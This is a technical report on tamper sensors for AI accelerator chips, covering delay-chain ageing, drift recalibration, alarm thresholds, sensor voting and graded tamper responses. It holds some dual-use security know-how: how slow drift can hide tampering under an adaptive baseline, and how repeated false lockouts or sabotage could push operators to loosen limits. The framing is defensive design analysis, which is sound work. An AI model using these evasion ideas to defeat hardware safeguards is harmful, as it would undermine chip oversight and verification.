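*On the Effect of Aging on Digital Sensors* (Anik, Guilley and colleagues, 2020) simulated a chain of 64 gates with flip-flops on the last 33. A new chain at 1.2 V and 25 °C read 18, so the signal edge passed about 49 gates per tick. A 1% slowdown therefore lowers the reading by about half a step. Warming the chain from 0 °C to 40 °C lowered the reading from 24 to 14.5, or about 0.24 steps per degree. Raising the supply from 1.0 V to 1.4 V increased it from 13.5 to 21.5.

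The simulated sensor raised an alarm when the reading fell below 13 or rose above 23. A healthy accelerator that warms by 20–40 °C between idle and full load would lower this sensor's reading by 5–10 steps, enough to raise a false alarm on the first day of use. A sensor in an accelerator therefore needs a wider alarm band or a temperature correction.

Correcting for temperature is difficult because a single chain can't distinguish heat from low voltage. In one design, the reading is 17 at 1.0 V and 85 °C, and also at 1.2 V and 105 °C. Anik, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues added a second chain with a supply 0.2 V lower (*On-Chip Voltage and Temperature Digital Sensor for Security, Reliability, and Portability*, 2020). Heat and voltage affect the two chains differently, so a small neural network could estimate both from the pair of readings. In simulations from −10 °C to 150 °C that left out ageing,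 its average errors were 3.9 °C and 0.014 V. An error of 3.9 °C is too large for correcting a single copper trace in a mesh.

### How use slows the chain

Bias temperature instability wears a transistor while it is switched on. The voltage on its gate, the terminal that controls it, traps charge at the edge of the silicon, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to switch. Part of this shift reverses when the transistor is off. Hot-carrier injection wears the transistor during switching, when fast-moving charges lodge in the insulation under the gate. A sensor that sends an edge down its chain at every tick switches as often as any circuit on the chip, so it is especially prone to hot-carrier injection.

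As the chain slows, its readings fall under all conditions, but the alarm limits stay where the factory set them. In a later simulation by the same group, the limits were 17 and 27. At 1.2 V and 90 °C, the reading fell from 18.5 to 16.5 in six months, causing a false alarm. At 1.3 V and 40 °C, it fell from 28 to 26.5, so the aged sensor missed an excess voltage that the new one had detected.

In the 2020 simulations, a sensor at 1.2 V and 24 °C lost one step in four months, 2.5 steps in two years and 3.5 steps in seven years. The seven-year loss is equivalent to warming the chain by about 15 °C. False alarms affected 21.5% of the simulated conditions after three years and 27.3% after seven. Missed detections peaked at 16.5% after 14 months, then fell to about 10% after five years.

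These percentages are shares of simulated operating conditions, so they can't be converted into false alarms per hour. The team tested 121 combinations of 11 temperatures and 11 voltages, and 27.3% is 33 of those combinations. An accelerator that always ran at an affected combination would be in alarm constantly, while one that stayed well inside the band would raise no false alarms. It is more useful for a specifier to know how many steps separate the accelerator's normal range from the nearest limit. The 2020 simulations also stop at 40 °C, which is cooler than a busy accelerator.

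Widening the band from 5 to 8 steps either side of the normal reading cut false alarms to about 15% after five years and missed detections to about a quarter. The drop in missed detections is misleading, because a detection counts as missed only if a new sensor with the same band would have raised an alarm. With a wider band, even a new sensor ignores larger disturbances, and these aren't counted as missed.

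The group's next study, *Detecting Failures and Attacks via Digital Sensors* (Anik, Danger and colleagues, 2021), found far fewer errors because it used a different test of correctness. It simulated a sensor beside part of a cipher circuit and counted an alarm as correct if the circuit gave wrong results under the same conditions. The sensor had a single lower limit of 17, its reading at the highest temperature and lowest voltage the design allowed. When new, it agreed with the circuit in 99.17% of 3,381 combinations of voltage and temperature, with 25 missed detections and 3 false alarms. Over seven simulated years, agreement never fell below 98.43%.

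Accuracy stayed high because the cipher circuit slowed along with the sensor. At 1.2 V, a new cipher circuit worked up to 105 °C, but after two years it failed above 94 °C. An alarm at 95 °C would then correctly warn of a malfunction, but for an accelerator whose owner faces a lockout, it would still be a false alarm because nobody would have tampered with the chip.

The 2021 design is still a good starting point for detecting voltage and clock attacks. Manufacturers leave a speed margin so that a chip keeps working as it ages, and an alarm threshold set near the point of failure would stay outside the normal range as long as that margin lasts. The design also avoids false alarms that separate voltage and temperature limits would cause. For example, a new cipher circuit still works at 95 °C and 1.2 V, but a fixed limit of 85 °C would trigger an alarm.

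This design requires extra factory testing. The team would set each chip's limit by averaging about 100 readings at its worst allowed condition, then store the result in memory that can be written only once. Ageing corrections would therefore have to be stored elsewhere.

### Correcting the drift with a rarely powered copy

Anik, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Aging Impacts in Digital Sensors via Run-time Calibration*, put two identical sensors side by side. One runs all the time. The other, the reference, has power for only eight clock ticks a month, or 672 ticks in seven years, so it hardly ages. Whenever both are on, the chip calculates

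δ = N_ref − N_active

and adds δ to every reading of the active sensor until the next comparison. This offset correction needs one adder and a small memory. Because δ also includes any manufacturing difference between the two sensors, they don't have to match perfectly.

The machine-learning version adds a linear regression, which computes a weighted sum of the active sensor's current reading and both sensors' readings from the last four comparisons. The chip then applies an offset to the result. The team trained the weights on 1,000 simulated data points from one pair of sensors and tested them on four other pairs.

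The table gives the average over seven simulated years for those four pairs, as a share of all the voltage and temperature combinations.

| Correction | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 17.8% |
| Offset | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Regression and offset | 4.7% | 2.8% |

Offset correction and regression each remove more than four-fifths of the false alarms. Regression almost halves the missed detections compared with the offset alone, but it gives slightly more false alarms, so it does not help an operator whose main worry is lockouts. It also needs about five multipliers, and every accelerator of a given model would carry the same trained weights. If the training pair aged differently from the chips in the field, the error would affect the whole fleet. Offset correction is the safer default for an accelerator because it uses only the chip's own two sensors.

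The same design has a check that needs no ageing correction. The sensor normally averages up to eight ticks to reduce noise, which can hide a very short glitch. It therefore also raises a flag when two consecutive readings differ by more than a set amount. Ageing takes months, so it can't cause such a jump, but a sudden change in load could because it disturbs the supply voltage.

The correction works only if the reference sensor ages much less than the active one. The chip has to cut the reference's power completely, because stopping only its clock would leave some of its transistors switched on and ageing. The two sensors also need the same temperature and supply voltage, so they sit next to each other. The signal that turns the reference on needs protection too, because if an attacker could keep the reference running for months, it would age like the active sensor, δ would shrink and false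 alarms would return.

The scheme also relies on δ being the same at every voltage and temperature, which is only approximately true. Error rates spiked when the monthly comparison took place under an unrepresentative condition, as in months 33 and 40. An accelerator could reduce the problem by comparing the sensors both when idle and at full load and storing an offset for each.

Offset correction is safer than recording a new baseline. If an attacker lowers the supply voltage during a comparison, both sensors slow down by similar amounts, so δ hardly changes and the low reading can still raise an alarm. A new baseline recorded at that moment would include the slowdown, and the attack would look normal. For the same reason, offsets can't correct a harmless change that affects both sensors, such as strain in the silicon as the package bends.

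The team tested the correction only in simulation. They also built eight sensors on an FPGA, next to a working encryption circuit, and raised the clock from 70 to 100 MHz, 2 MHz at a time. Encryption failed above 86 MHz, where the sensors read about 8.5, and their readings mostly agreed to within half a step. This shows that the sensors can detect a clock attack on real silicon. The team didn't vary the voltage or temperature or age the FPGA, so they couldn't test the recalibration on it.

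### What hot, busy accelerators add

The three sets of ageing simulations use different chains, so their readings are hard to compare directly. The formula for N converts each reading into the time an edge takes to pass through one gate.

| Simulated use for seven years | Reading when new | Reading after seven years | Slowdown per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V, 24 °C | 18.5 | 15 | 8% |
| 1.2 V, 95 °C | 19 | 14.5 | 19% |
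| 1.2 V, 100 °C, then read at 1.0 V and 85 °C | 53 | 38 | 36% |

The last row is from *Aging-Induced Failure Prognosis via Digital Sensors* (Anik, Reefat and colleagues, 2023). Its slowdown is larger partly because wear slows circuits more at low voltage, so 19% is the fairer comparison with 8%. High temperature more than doubles the drift, and higher voltage speeds it up further. In the 2021 study, the highest temperature at which the cipher circuit worked fell from 105 °C to 86 °C over seven years at 1.2 V, but from 125 °C to 6 °C at 1.4 V.

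These figures are probably too pessimistic for a commercial accelerator, which normally stays below 85 °C and whose designers allow for ageing when they set its voltage and clock. All the simulations model 45-nanometre transistors, several generations older than those in current GPUs. Modern chips use lower voltages, and at a low enough voltage a chip can run faster as it warms, so a temperature correction copied from these studies could have the wrong sign. Ageing should have an effect in the same direction, but whoever writes the specification will need measurements from the accelerator's own manufacturing process.

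Sensors drift fastest when new, because wear from bias temperature instability grows roughly with the sixth root of time. A sensor that loses two steps in six months would lose about 1.5 of them in the first month, before the first monthly comparison. Running the accelerator hot for some days before release, as already suggested for the package, and comparing the sensors daily at first would deal with most of this early drift.

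Long shutdowns have the opposite effect because part of the wear reverses. A spare accelerator that has spent six months on a shelf will be slightly faster than when it last compared its sensors, so its stored δ will be too large. It should compare them again at start-up, before the alarm becomes active.

Accelerators also change their clock and voltage often. The recalibration design allows for two or three fixed settings, each with its own limits, but a GPU may adjust its speed in many small steps as its power and temperature change. Slowing the clock by 10% at the same voltage gives the edge 11% more time per tick. In the 2020 sensor, this would raise the reading by more than five steps, enough to cause a false alarm. The sensor should either use its own fixed clock or have limits for every speed the accelerator can use.

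Sensors also age at different rates within a fleet. Those on GPUs at the hotter rear of an air-cooled server will drift faster than those in front, so one drift table for all chips would fit neither group well. The method in the 2023 study doesn't need a temperature history. It uses readings from the active sensor, a reference and a second reference at a lower voltage. A neural network uses these to predict the active sensor's future reading, assuming that voltage and temperature stay the same. An operator could use this forecast to schedule a check before a healthy accelerator reaches its alarm limit.

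### Sensors that read the whole package

A delay chain responds to its own supply voltage and temperature, so it may miss a probe touching a wire elsewhere in the package. Impedance sensing can cover more of the package. Of the whole-package methods here, Monfared and colleagues tested theirs on the hardware most like an accelerator, a package with several dies, while the *PDNPulse* tests used circuit boards.

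The frequencies measured determine which harmless changes affect an impedance reading. The voltage regulator and the board's capacitors dominate the reading at low frequencies, and the interposer and the dies dominate it at high frequencies. Replacing a voltage regulator would change the low-frequency part of the profile without touching the package, so a sensor meant to protect only the package should ignore that part.

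Monfared and colleagues note that reconfiguring the neighbouring dies can also change the impedance profile. Switching blocks of circuits on or off in a GPU would probably do the same, so the accelerator should take its impedance reading in one fixed idle state, for example at start-up.

Drift in the delay chains that measure the ripple also affects the method. If a chain's gates become 8% slower, the same supply ripple gives a reading about 7% smaller. The sensitive *t*-test that Monfared and colleagues use could flag such a change as tampering. A rarely powered reference chain could correct for the drift, though nobody seems to have tried adding one to this method.

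Their protection against replayed readings means more baselines to record. For each check, the verifier picks a random combination of sensors, current-drawing circuits and frequencies, and each combination has its own healthy profile. A manufacturer that wanted 100 combinations at ten temperatures would have to record 1,000 profiles per accelerator.

**Delay between dies.** A die can also time signals arriving from its neighbour across the interposer and use the small differences in delay between wires as a fingerprint, as Deric and Holcomb proposed in 2022. Replacing a die or attaching a probe would change some of these delays. Monfared and colleagues point out that this method needs a direct signal connection between the two dies, while impedance sensing does not.

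Temperature would affect these delays unevenly, because the sending and receiving dies can differ by 5–10 °C. At the 2020 simulation's sensitivity of about 0.5% per degree, a 10 °C difference would change a sending circuit's delay by about 5% relative to the receiver. Comparing neighbouring wires between the same two dies should cancel most of this temperature effect, but it wouldn't cancel ageing if some wires carry more traffic than others.

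In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues tested the radio-response option that Petrie and Aarne mention. They placed two antennas inside a metal case, and a robot simulated probing by lowering metal needles through small holes in the lid.

In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles as thin as 0.1 mm once they were 16 mm deep. Detection was harder in a running server, because its fans moved and its temperature changed with the computing load. Staat and colleagues reported reliable detection there for ten days, but with needles 1 mm thick, inserted 40 mm deep, almost halfway through the 90 mm high server.

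Thermal expansion explains the loss of sensitivity. A steel case 76 cm long, the length of that server, grows by about 0.3 mm when it warms by 30 °C. At the shortest radio wavelength in the tests, about 3 cm, a wave that crosses the case ten times before reaching the antenna would arrive about 33° out of phase from this expansion alone. A tray of four accelerators, which can give off nearly 5 kilowatts, may need a wider alarm limit than the server did.

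Ten days on one server is too short to show that false alarms are rare. Even with none in that time, the true rate could be as high as one every 80 hours at 95% confidence, or 12.5 million FIT. That is about 60,000 times the most lenient limit calculated earlier.

Radio sensing makes repairs easier, since a technician can open the case, close it and record a new baseline, whereas opening the case would destroy a mesh. But the monitor must run continuously, and Staat and colleagues say that it has to treat even a temporary loss of its own power as a loss of integrity. If the backup battery were flat during a power cut, the monitor would therefore treat the outage as tampering, and if the enclosure surrounded a whole tray, this could lock out all four accelerators.

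## Deciding when a reading counts as tampering and what the chip then does

All the sensors described so far produce a number, and someone has to choose the limit beyond which that number counts as tampering. The choice is easiest for a sensor whose only fault is random noise.

### A limit for random noise

Suppose each sensor takes one reading a second. In five years, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators takes

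100,000 × 5 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ readings

If the noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the chance that a healthy reading lies more than z standard deviations above the average is about

Q(z) ≈ e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π))

Keeping the expected number of false alarms across the whole fleet to no more than one in five years requires a Q(z) of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. That means setting the limit at 7.4 standard deviations, or 7.5 if low readings also count as tampering.

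A persistence check, which raises an alarm only when three consecutive readings exceed the limit, allows a much tighter limit. If the noise in each reading is independent, the chance of a false alarm is Q(z)³, and the limit falls to about 3.9 standard deviations.

Accepting more false alarms barely lowers the limits. At 100 FIT, the example fleet is allowed 440 false alarms in five years, yet the limits drop only to 6.6 and 3.4. The tail of a bell curve falls so steeply that a small increase in the limit removes almost all the false alarms.

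Real noise also has outliers that don't follow the curve. If a stray particle or a bad connection corrupts one reading in a billion, the fleet gets about 16,000 false alarms even with the limit at 7.4. The persistence check removes nearly all of these, because three corrupted readings in a row are extremely unlikely. This is probably a better reason to use the check than the tighter limit is.

The three readings must be independent, though. A single power swing during training can last through all three readings if they are taken a second apart. Spacing them a minute apart fixes this, but confirming an alarm then takes two minutes.

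### Why drift sets the smallest detectable attack

Noise varies randomly from one reading to the next, but drift persists. Suppose a sensor has drifted by four standard deviations. With a single-reading limit of 7.4, a margin of 3.4 remains, and the accelerator raises a false alarm about every 50 minutes. With three readings and a limit of 3.9, the drift alone exceeds the limit, and a false alarm comes within about 12 seconds.

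Even a small drift causes more false alarms with the three-reading persistence check than with the single-reading rule, because the persistence check's limit is closer to the normal reading. If every sensor in the fleet drifted by one standard deviation and stayed there, the single-reading rule would produce about 1,200 false alarms in five years, and the three-reading check would produce about 70,000.

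The designer therefore has to widen the limit by a drift allowance D, the largest harmless change the sensor should tolerate in either direction. With noise σ, the limit becomes

T = D + zσ

A sensor may already have drifted to one end of its allowance when an attack pushes its reading towards the other. To be sure of reaching the limit, the attack has to move the reading by

A = 2D + zσ

An attack of this size puts half the readings beyond the limit, so three in a row occur after 14 readings on average.

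For the capacitive cover from the mesh section, reducing the allowance for heat drift improves detection more than reducing noise does. A single reading has noise of 129 points, and most heat shifts are within 700 points. With the three-reading limit, the smallest attack the sensor is sure to detect is about 1,900 points. Averaging ten readings before each check cuts the noise to 39 points but lowers the smallest detectable attack only to about 1,550. Halving the drift allowance instead lowers it to about 1,200.

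If drift can only go one way, as it mostly does when a delay chain ages, the designer can widen the limit on that side alone. The smallest detectable attack is then D + zσ. Whether drift goes one way or both, better temperature correction improves detection more than a quieter circuit does.

### Letting the baseline move

A designer can reduce the drift allowance by letting the stored baseline follow the readings. A common rule moves the baseline B a small fraction a of the way towards each new reading x:

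B ← B + a(x − B)

Ageing then never builds up into an alarm, but the baseline also follows slow tampering. If the reading changes by r per update, the baseline trails it by r/a, so with an alarm limit of L, a change slower than aL per update never raises an alarm.

If the simulated delay sensor's limits are five steps either side of its normal reading, and the chip moves the baseline 5% of the way toward the current reading once a day, an attacker can shift the reading by 0.25 steps a day without triggering an alarm. That is 30 times faster than the sensor aged in its first four months. It corresponds to lowering the supply voltage by about 12 millivolts a day, or from 1.2 V to 1.0 V in 16 days.

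Smoke detectors have the same problem. Dust settles in the detector and raises its reading, so some detectors raise their alarm threshold to compensate, but a slow fire could then be mistaken for dust. IFSEC Global, a security trade outlet, summarises two rules in the European EN 54 standards that prevent this. If smoke density rises by more than a quarter of the initial threshold per hour, a compensating detector may take at most 1.6 times as long to trigger as an uncompensated one, plus 100 seconds. Compensation may also never raise the threshold above 1.6 times its initial value, so even a slower fire eventually triggers the alarm. ISO's smoke-detector standard (2023) also has a clause on slowly developing fires.

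Borrowing the factor of 1.6 for the delay sensor would let its five-step limit move by three steps. At the simulated rate, ageing would use up those three steps in about four and a half years. The accelerator would then need an inspection shortly before the end of a five-year life, which seems tolerable.

A limit on the total change works better than a limit on the rate alone. The third option is to predict the drift from the chip's measured temperature and operating hours and let the baseline move only within a narrow margin around the prediction.

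| Limit on the baseline | Harmless drift it must cover | Change it could hide, beyond the alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate: three steps a year | the first four months, when ageing is fastest | 15 steps in five years |
| Total: 3.5 steps | seven years of ageing | 3.5 steps, even in a new chip |
| Prediction, with a margin of half a step | differences between the prediction and the real chip | about one step |

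The prediction sets the tightest limit, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. If the wear model is wrong for a new manufacturing process, every chip shares the error, and many may raise false alarms in the same month. An attacker could also enlarge the allowance by warming the thermometer or advancing the hour counter. A sensible design would use the prediction for routine correction and keep the total limit as a backstop that no thermometer reading can change.

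Delay chains avoid much of this problem because an attacker's voltage change also slows the rarely powered reference sensor described earlier, but meshes have no such reference.

### Voting between sensors

Adding sensors lets the designer trade false alarms against missed detections. Suppose the sensors fail independently, each with probability p of a false alarm and probability q of missing an attack.

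| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm | Missed detection |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 2p − p² | q² |
| Both of two sensors | p² | 2q − q² |
| Any two of three sensors | 3p² − 2p³ | 3q² − 2q³ |

If each sensor had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and their errors were independent, two-of-three voting would cut false alarms by a factor of more than 300,000 compared with a single sensor. But the sensors share a package, a power supply and a cooler, so the same event can disturb all of them.

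Industrial safety engineers have a simple model for this. Chemical plants and oil platforms use automatic shutdown systems with redundant sensors, designed under the international standard IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart, IEC 61511. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each sensor's failures come from common causes that affect every sensor at once. For two-of-three voting,

P(false alarm) ≈ 3[(1 − β)p]² + βp

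With β at 5%, the first term is about 3 in a trillion and the second is 5 in 100 million. Common cause accounts for nearly all the false alarms, so voting lowers their rate only about twentyfold. The next table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of attacks and that 5% of misses also have a common cause.

| Rule | False alarms per million, independent | False alarms per million, 5% common cause | Misses, independent | Misses, 5% common cause |
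|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 2 | 1.95 | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Both of two | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 1.99% | 1.94% |
| Two of three | 0.000003 | 0.05 | 0.03% | 0.08% |

Two-of-three voting is the best compromise, with the same false-alarm rate as requiring two sensors to agree and far fewer misses. exida, a functional-safety company, points out that common-cause failures slightly reduce false alarms when either of two sensors can raise one. An event that affects both sensors produces one alarm instead of two.

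The twentyfold figure may be optimistic. In their teaching slides *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand compare it with a Norwegian method called PDS, which doubles the common-cause term for two-of-three voting to account for events that disturb two sensors but not the third. The doubling reduces the improvement to tenfold.

Field data also suggest a larger β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommends a β of 15% for process transmitters and for fire and gas detectors, compared with 6–7% in the industry's earlier data handbook. At 15%, two-of-three voting improves the rate less than sevenfold.

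However, those data cover dangerous failures that went undetected, which correspond to missed detections. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that false trips can have different shared causes from dangerous failures. For example, a stuck actuator stops a valve from closing but doesn't make it close too early. Nobody seems to have published a β for false alarms from tamper sensors, so a specifier should calculate with several values of β.

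**Sensors that stay faulty.** Sensors can also raise false alarms at different times and still outvote the third. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the rate for M-of-N voting, which for two of three is

rate = 6[(1 − β)λ]² × MDT + βλ

Here λ is the false-alarm rate of one sensor and MDT is the mean time that a faulty sensor stays faulty. Any of the three sensors can fail first, and either of the other two can fail before someone repairs the first, which gives the factor of six.

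At 1,000 FIT per sensor and with repairs taking one day, pairs of independent faults add only 0.1 FIT to the 50 FIT from common cause. But nobody can repair a sensor sealed in a package. If a faulty sensor stays faulty for five years, these pairs add about 110 FIT on average. The total is then 160 FIT, only about six times lower than the 1,000 FIT of a single sensor.

The accelerator could ignore a sensor that has disagreed with the other two for a month, and require both remaining sensors to agree. This prevents most of those false alarms but raises the share of missed attacks to about 2%. An attacker could also exploit the rule by mildly disturbing one sensor, waiting a month and then disabling another.

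Using different kinds of sensor lowers β, since heat affects a mesh and a radio monitor differently. Two-of-three voting between a mesh, a delay chain and a radio monitor would miss every attack that only one of them can detect, such as a voltage glitch. The chip should therefore vote among sensors of the same kind and treat an alarm from any kind as tampering. The false alarm rates then add up, so three kinds at 50 FIT each give 150 FIT.

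Petrie and Aarne suggest avoiding a single point of failure with a network of sensors, each able to trigger the tamper response on its own. The sensors' false alarm rates would also add up, so with ten sensors, each would have to stay below 10 FIT for the package to stay below 100.

Voting can't prevent alarms about events that really happened. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish a fire detector triggered by reflected sunlight from one triggered by a real flame from authorised welding. An authorised cooler removal is like the welding, because three healthy sensors may all correctly detect it.

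A sensor with a **silent failure** misses every attack until the next test, so the length of time between tests matters. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (The 61508 Association, 2024) reproduces formulas from the standard that include this interval. With a silent failure rate of 1,000 FIT and no tests for five years, a single sensor is not working 2.2% of the time on average. Two-of-three voting reduces the chance of missing an attack for this reason to about 0.3%, but a single sensor with a daily self-test is not working only about 0.001% of the time. A mesh circuit could test itself by briefly switching in a small resistor and checking that the reading changes by the right amount.

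### Six responses, from a log entry to a dead chip

Fielded security hardware already offers most of the responses that an accelerator would need.

An accelerator should copy each tamper event to permanent memory before doing anything else, because a reset can clear the flags that record it. This happens on PolarFire, an FPGA family from Microchip that has 32 tamper flags. According to Microchip's *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features*, the customer's own logic can ignore a flag or act on it. Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the FPGA monitors clock frequency, voltage and temperature against limits that the customer sets.

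One possible response to a suspicious reading is to require remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its own state and a remote verifier checks the signature. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could send a frequent signal that all is well, and that somebody should investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. A false alarm at this stage does almost no harm. But an attacker who has already extracted the signing key can forge the report, so attestation is useful only as an early response. A network fault could also stop the signals from a whole building.

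**Throttling the chip** delays the other accelerators in a synchronous training job, because they have to wait for it. Halving the speed of one chip in the 480-accelerator job from the cost section could waste up to $1,440 an hour. After about three and a half hours, the waste could exceed the $4,900 cost of stopping the job and restarting it without the chip. Throttling suits accelerators that work alone, such as those answering users' requests.

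Utimaco's *Atalla Cryptographic Subsystem Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2025) describes a plug-in security module for banks that treats harmless-looking conditions as reset events and breaches as tamper events. A reset event stops the module until the cause is gone, while a tamper event makes it erase its keys and stop working permanently.

| Condition | Temporary stop | Permanent key erasure |
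|---|---|---|
| Cold | +5 °C | −20 °C |
| Heat | +63 °C | +100 °C |
| 12 V supply from the host computer | below 9.6 V or above 14.4 V | no |
| Backup battery, when host power is off | no | below 8 V |
| Card removed from its slot | until an authorised person resumes operation | no |
| Enclosure penetrated | no | always |

An accelerator could copy this structure but not the module's temperature limits. An air-cooled accelerator running at 72 °C would never leave the temporary stop, and memory at 95 °C would be only five degrees below the limit at which the keys are erased. The module draws at most 91 watts, so it can easily keep a wide gap between its normal operating temperature and the erasure limit. An accelerator's limits would need to be based on its own recorded range and to treat −40 °C during unpowered transport as normal.

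One response to tampering is to erase the keys. The Atalla module does this within 500 microseconds of detecting a breach. PolarFire customers can choose how much to destroy. Microchip's *Zeroization* describes a mode that removes the customer's data and keys and returns the device to its factory state, so the customer can program it again. The other mode also destroys the factory keys, after which the device can only provide a certificate proving the erasure. The certificate includes a random number that the customer supplies, so nobody can reuse an old certificate.

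PolarFire's tamper-control block defaults to the reusable mode, but if the customer leaves out that block, the device uses the non-recoverable mode. Anyone buying accelerators with such options should check this setting before delivery.

After an alarm, a chip can erase its keys or permanently disable itself. Erasing a key stops an accelerator only if the chip needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once, perhaps from a manufacturer's employee, might be able to use it on every erased accelerator. To avoid this weakness, they propose spreading thousands or millions of antifuses across the chip, which would close after an alarm and permanently disable it. Only the chip's manufacturer could build these in, so for existing accelerators they suggest capacitors that discharge into critical circuits.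 The conference talk abstract *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) argues that physical destruction protects secrets better than erasure.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A strong automatic response is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than its false alarms cause. With a single attack, the example fleet has about 440 false alarms for each real one at 100 FIT. Each permanent lockout costs $70,600, so automatic permanent disablement is worthwhile only if a successful attack would cause more than about $31 million of harm. For a recoverable lock, the threshold is about $5 million.

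A government might put the harm from a forged treaty report far above $31 million, but a company protecting its own rented chips probably would not put its losses that high. The calculation also assumes that the response stops the attack, which favours acting early with a mild response and saving severe ones for stronger evidence. One possible scheme follows.

| Evidence | Likely harmless cause | Response |
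|---|---|---|
| One reading past the limit | noise or a corrupted reading | log |
| Baseline close to its total limit | ageing | log, attest and schedule an inspection |
| Temperature or supply outside the normal range | coolant failure or power cut | lock until the condition ends |
| One mesh layer open near a die corner | fatigue crack | attest, then lock if the fault spreads |
| Both mesh layers open where their tracks cross | a severe crack, which should be rare | erase the keys at once |
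| Keys erased and an inspector confirms a breach | none likely | disable permanently |

In the last row, people decide whether to disable a chip permanently. This is weaker than automatic disablement against an owner who no longer minds being caught and won't let an inspector in. A treaty that has to stop such an owner may need automatic disablement, and its designers would have to make that trigger's false-alarm rate far lower than the others'.

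### How long to wait before acting

Waiting lets the sensor confirm an alarm but also gives an attacker more time. The right delay depends on how far the attacker is from the circuits when the alarm starts. A drill advancing one millimetre a second takes five seconds to cross a five-millimetre gap between the mesh and the circuits. A check that needs three readings takes two seconds at one reading a second, but two minutes at one reading a minute, by which time the drill would have reached the circuits.

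Faster readings shorten the check without causing many more false alarms. At 1,000 readings a second, the fleet takes 1,000 times as many readings, but the three-reading limit rises only from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations, and confirmation takes two milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that active sensing can respond in close to a millisecond. Faster readings work only for noise that changes from one millisecond to the next, such as noise in the measuring circuit.

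Heat is harder to rule out because a package may take minutes to return to a known temperature. If the accelerator leaves its keys in memory while it waits, they are vulnerable even if it halts the computation.

It is better to erase the keys quickly and allow them to be replaced. The accelerator wipes its keys within milliseconds and spends the next hour repeating the measurement at a known temperature. If it finds nothing wrong, an authorised person can load new keys. The operator loses some work and the time needed for approval, but keeps a working chip. The weakness is that a person or system outside the chip can issue keys, and so becomes a target.

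If a designer allows a waiting period, cutting the power must not cancel it. PolarFire sets a permanent flag before it begins erasing and, if the power fails, resumes erasing at the next start. An accelerator could record a pending alarm in the same way. The mesh must also stay active during the wait, so that an attacker can't overheat the package to start the wait and then drill.

### Sabotage through the sensor

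A tamper response also gives a saboteur a way to disable accelerators without defeating any security. Someone who wants to stop a rival's training run could overheat a cooling loop, disconnect backup batteries or pierce an enclosure. Removing the Atalla module's batteries erases its keys, and Utimaco's policy describes this as a legitimate way for a user to wipe the device. In an accelerator with antifuses, the same act could destroy a chip worth $55,000.

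Petrie and Aarne suggest checking an accelerator's workload with several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs, so that one backdoored processor can't approve forbidden work. They add that this may make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the accelerator. If every processor must agree before the accelerator runs, any one of them can stop it. With two-of-three voting, a saboteur has to compromise two.

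Tamper sensors should trigger a permanent response only on evidence that is hard to produce from outside the package. A room heater or a faulty power supply can cause high temperatures or low voltages in hundreds of accelerators at once, so these readings should lead at most to a recoverable lock. Breaking both layers of a mesh requires physical work on each accelerator, so it can justify a permanent response. An insider could still drill into the packages, but would have to do so one at a time and could destroy the chips even without tamper sensors.

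Repeated mild attacks may be a greater danger. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust in a safety system and can lead them to bypass it. A patient attacker could cause a harmless-looking lockout every few days until the operator asks for wider limits, and then attack within them. Widening a limit should therefore need the same authorisation as unlocking a chip.

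## Testing the sensor before release

Operators have little reason to ask for wider limits if the sensor almost never locks a healthy accelerator. A manufacturer can find out how rare these false locks are by keeping the sensor on and recording its readings during qualification, the stress tests a chip design must pass before sale.

The usual plan is *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as JESD47, from JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body. It sets out baseline tests for new products and for changes in how a manufacturer makes them. In the 2022 edition, JEDEC limited the plan to devices not yet soldered to a board, and noted that estimating a failure rate usually takes more parts than qualification does. It also told manufacturers to look for new failure mechanisms before relying on the standard tests. One example is a tamper mesh that drifts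 past its alarm limit while the chip still works.

### What each test does to a package

The parts first go through simulated board assembly. *Industry-Standard Reliability Tests*, a reference page for chip engineers, lists the steps as a 24-hour bake at 125 °C, a soak in humid air and three passes through reflow, at about 260 °C for lead-free parts.

**Temperature cycling** then moves the parts between hot and cold air. Since its 2009 edition, JEDEC's *Temperature Cycling* has required the parts themselves, not just the chamber air, to reach the extreme temperatures. That edition also added a caution about test conditions above the glass transition temperature of a plastic package. Many underfills soften between 100 °C and 150 °C, so a false alarm at the hottest point of a cycle may come from softening that never happens in an accelerator at 85 °C.

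**Power cycling** can refer to either of two JEDEC methods. *Power and Temperature Cycling* (A105, 2020) takes the device to its temperature extremes in a chamber while the tester switches the power on and off. *Power Cycling* (A122, 2023) heats the device with its own power, so the dies get hotter than the substrate, as they do in a server. A122 also has options for standby and small cycles, which resemble the pauses in a training job, and it is meant to test solder joints and thermal interface material. It is the better choice for an accelerator. The difference between the methods can affect results enough that engineers model it. For example, a simulation in Chip Scale Review (2021) compared a uniformly cycled package with one heated from inside its processor and memory dies.

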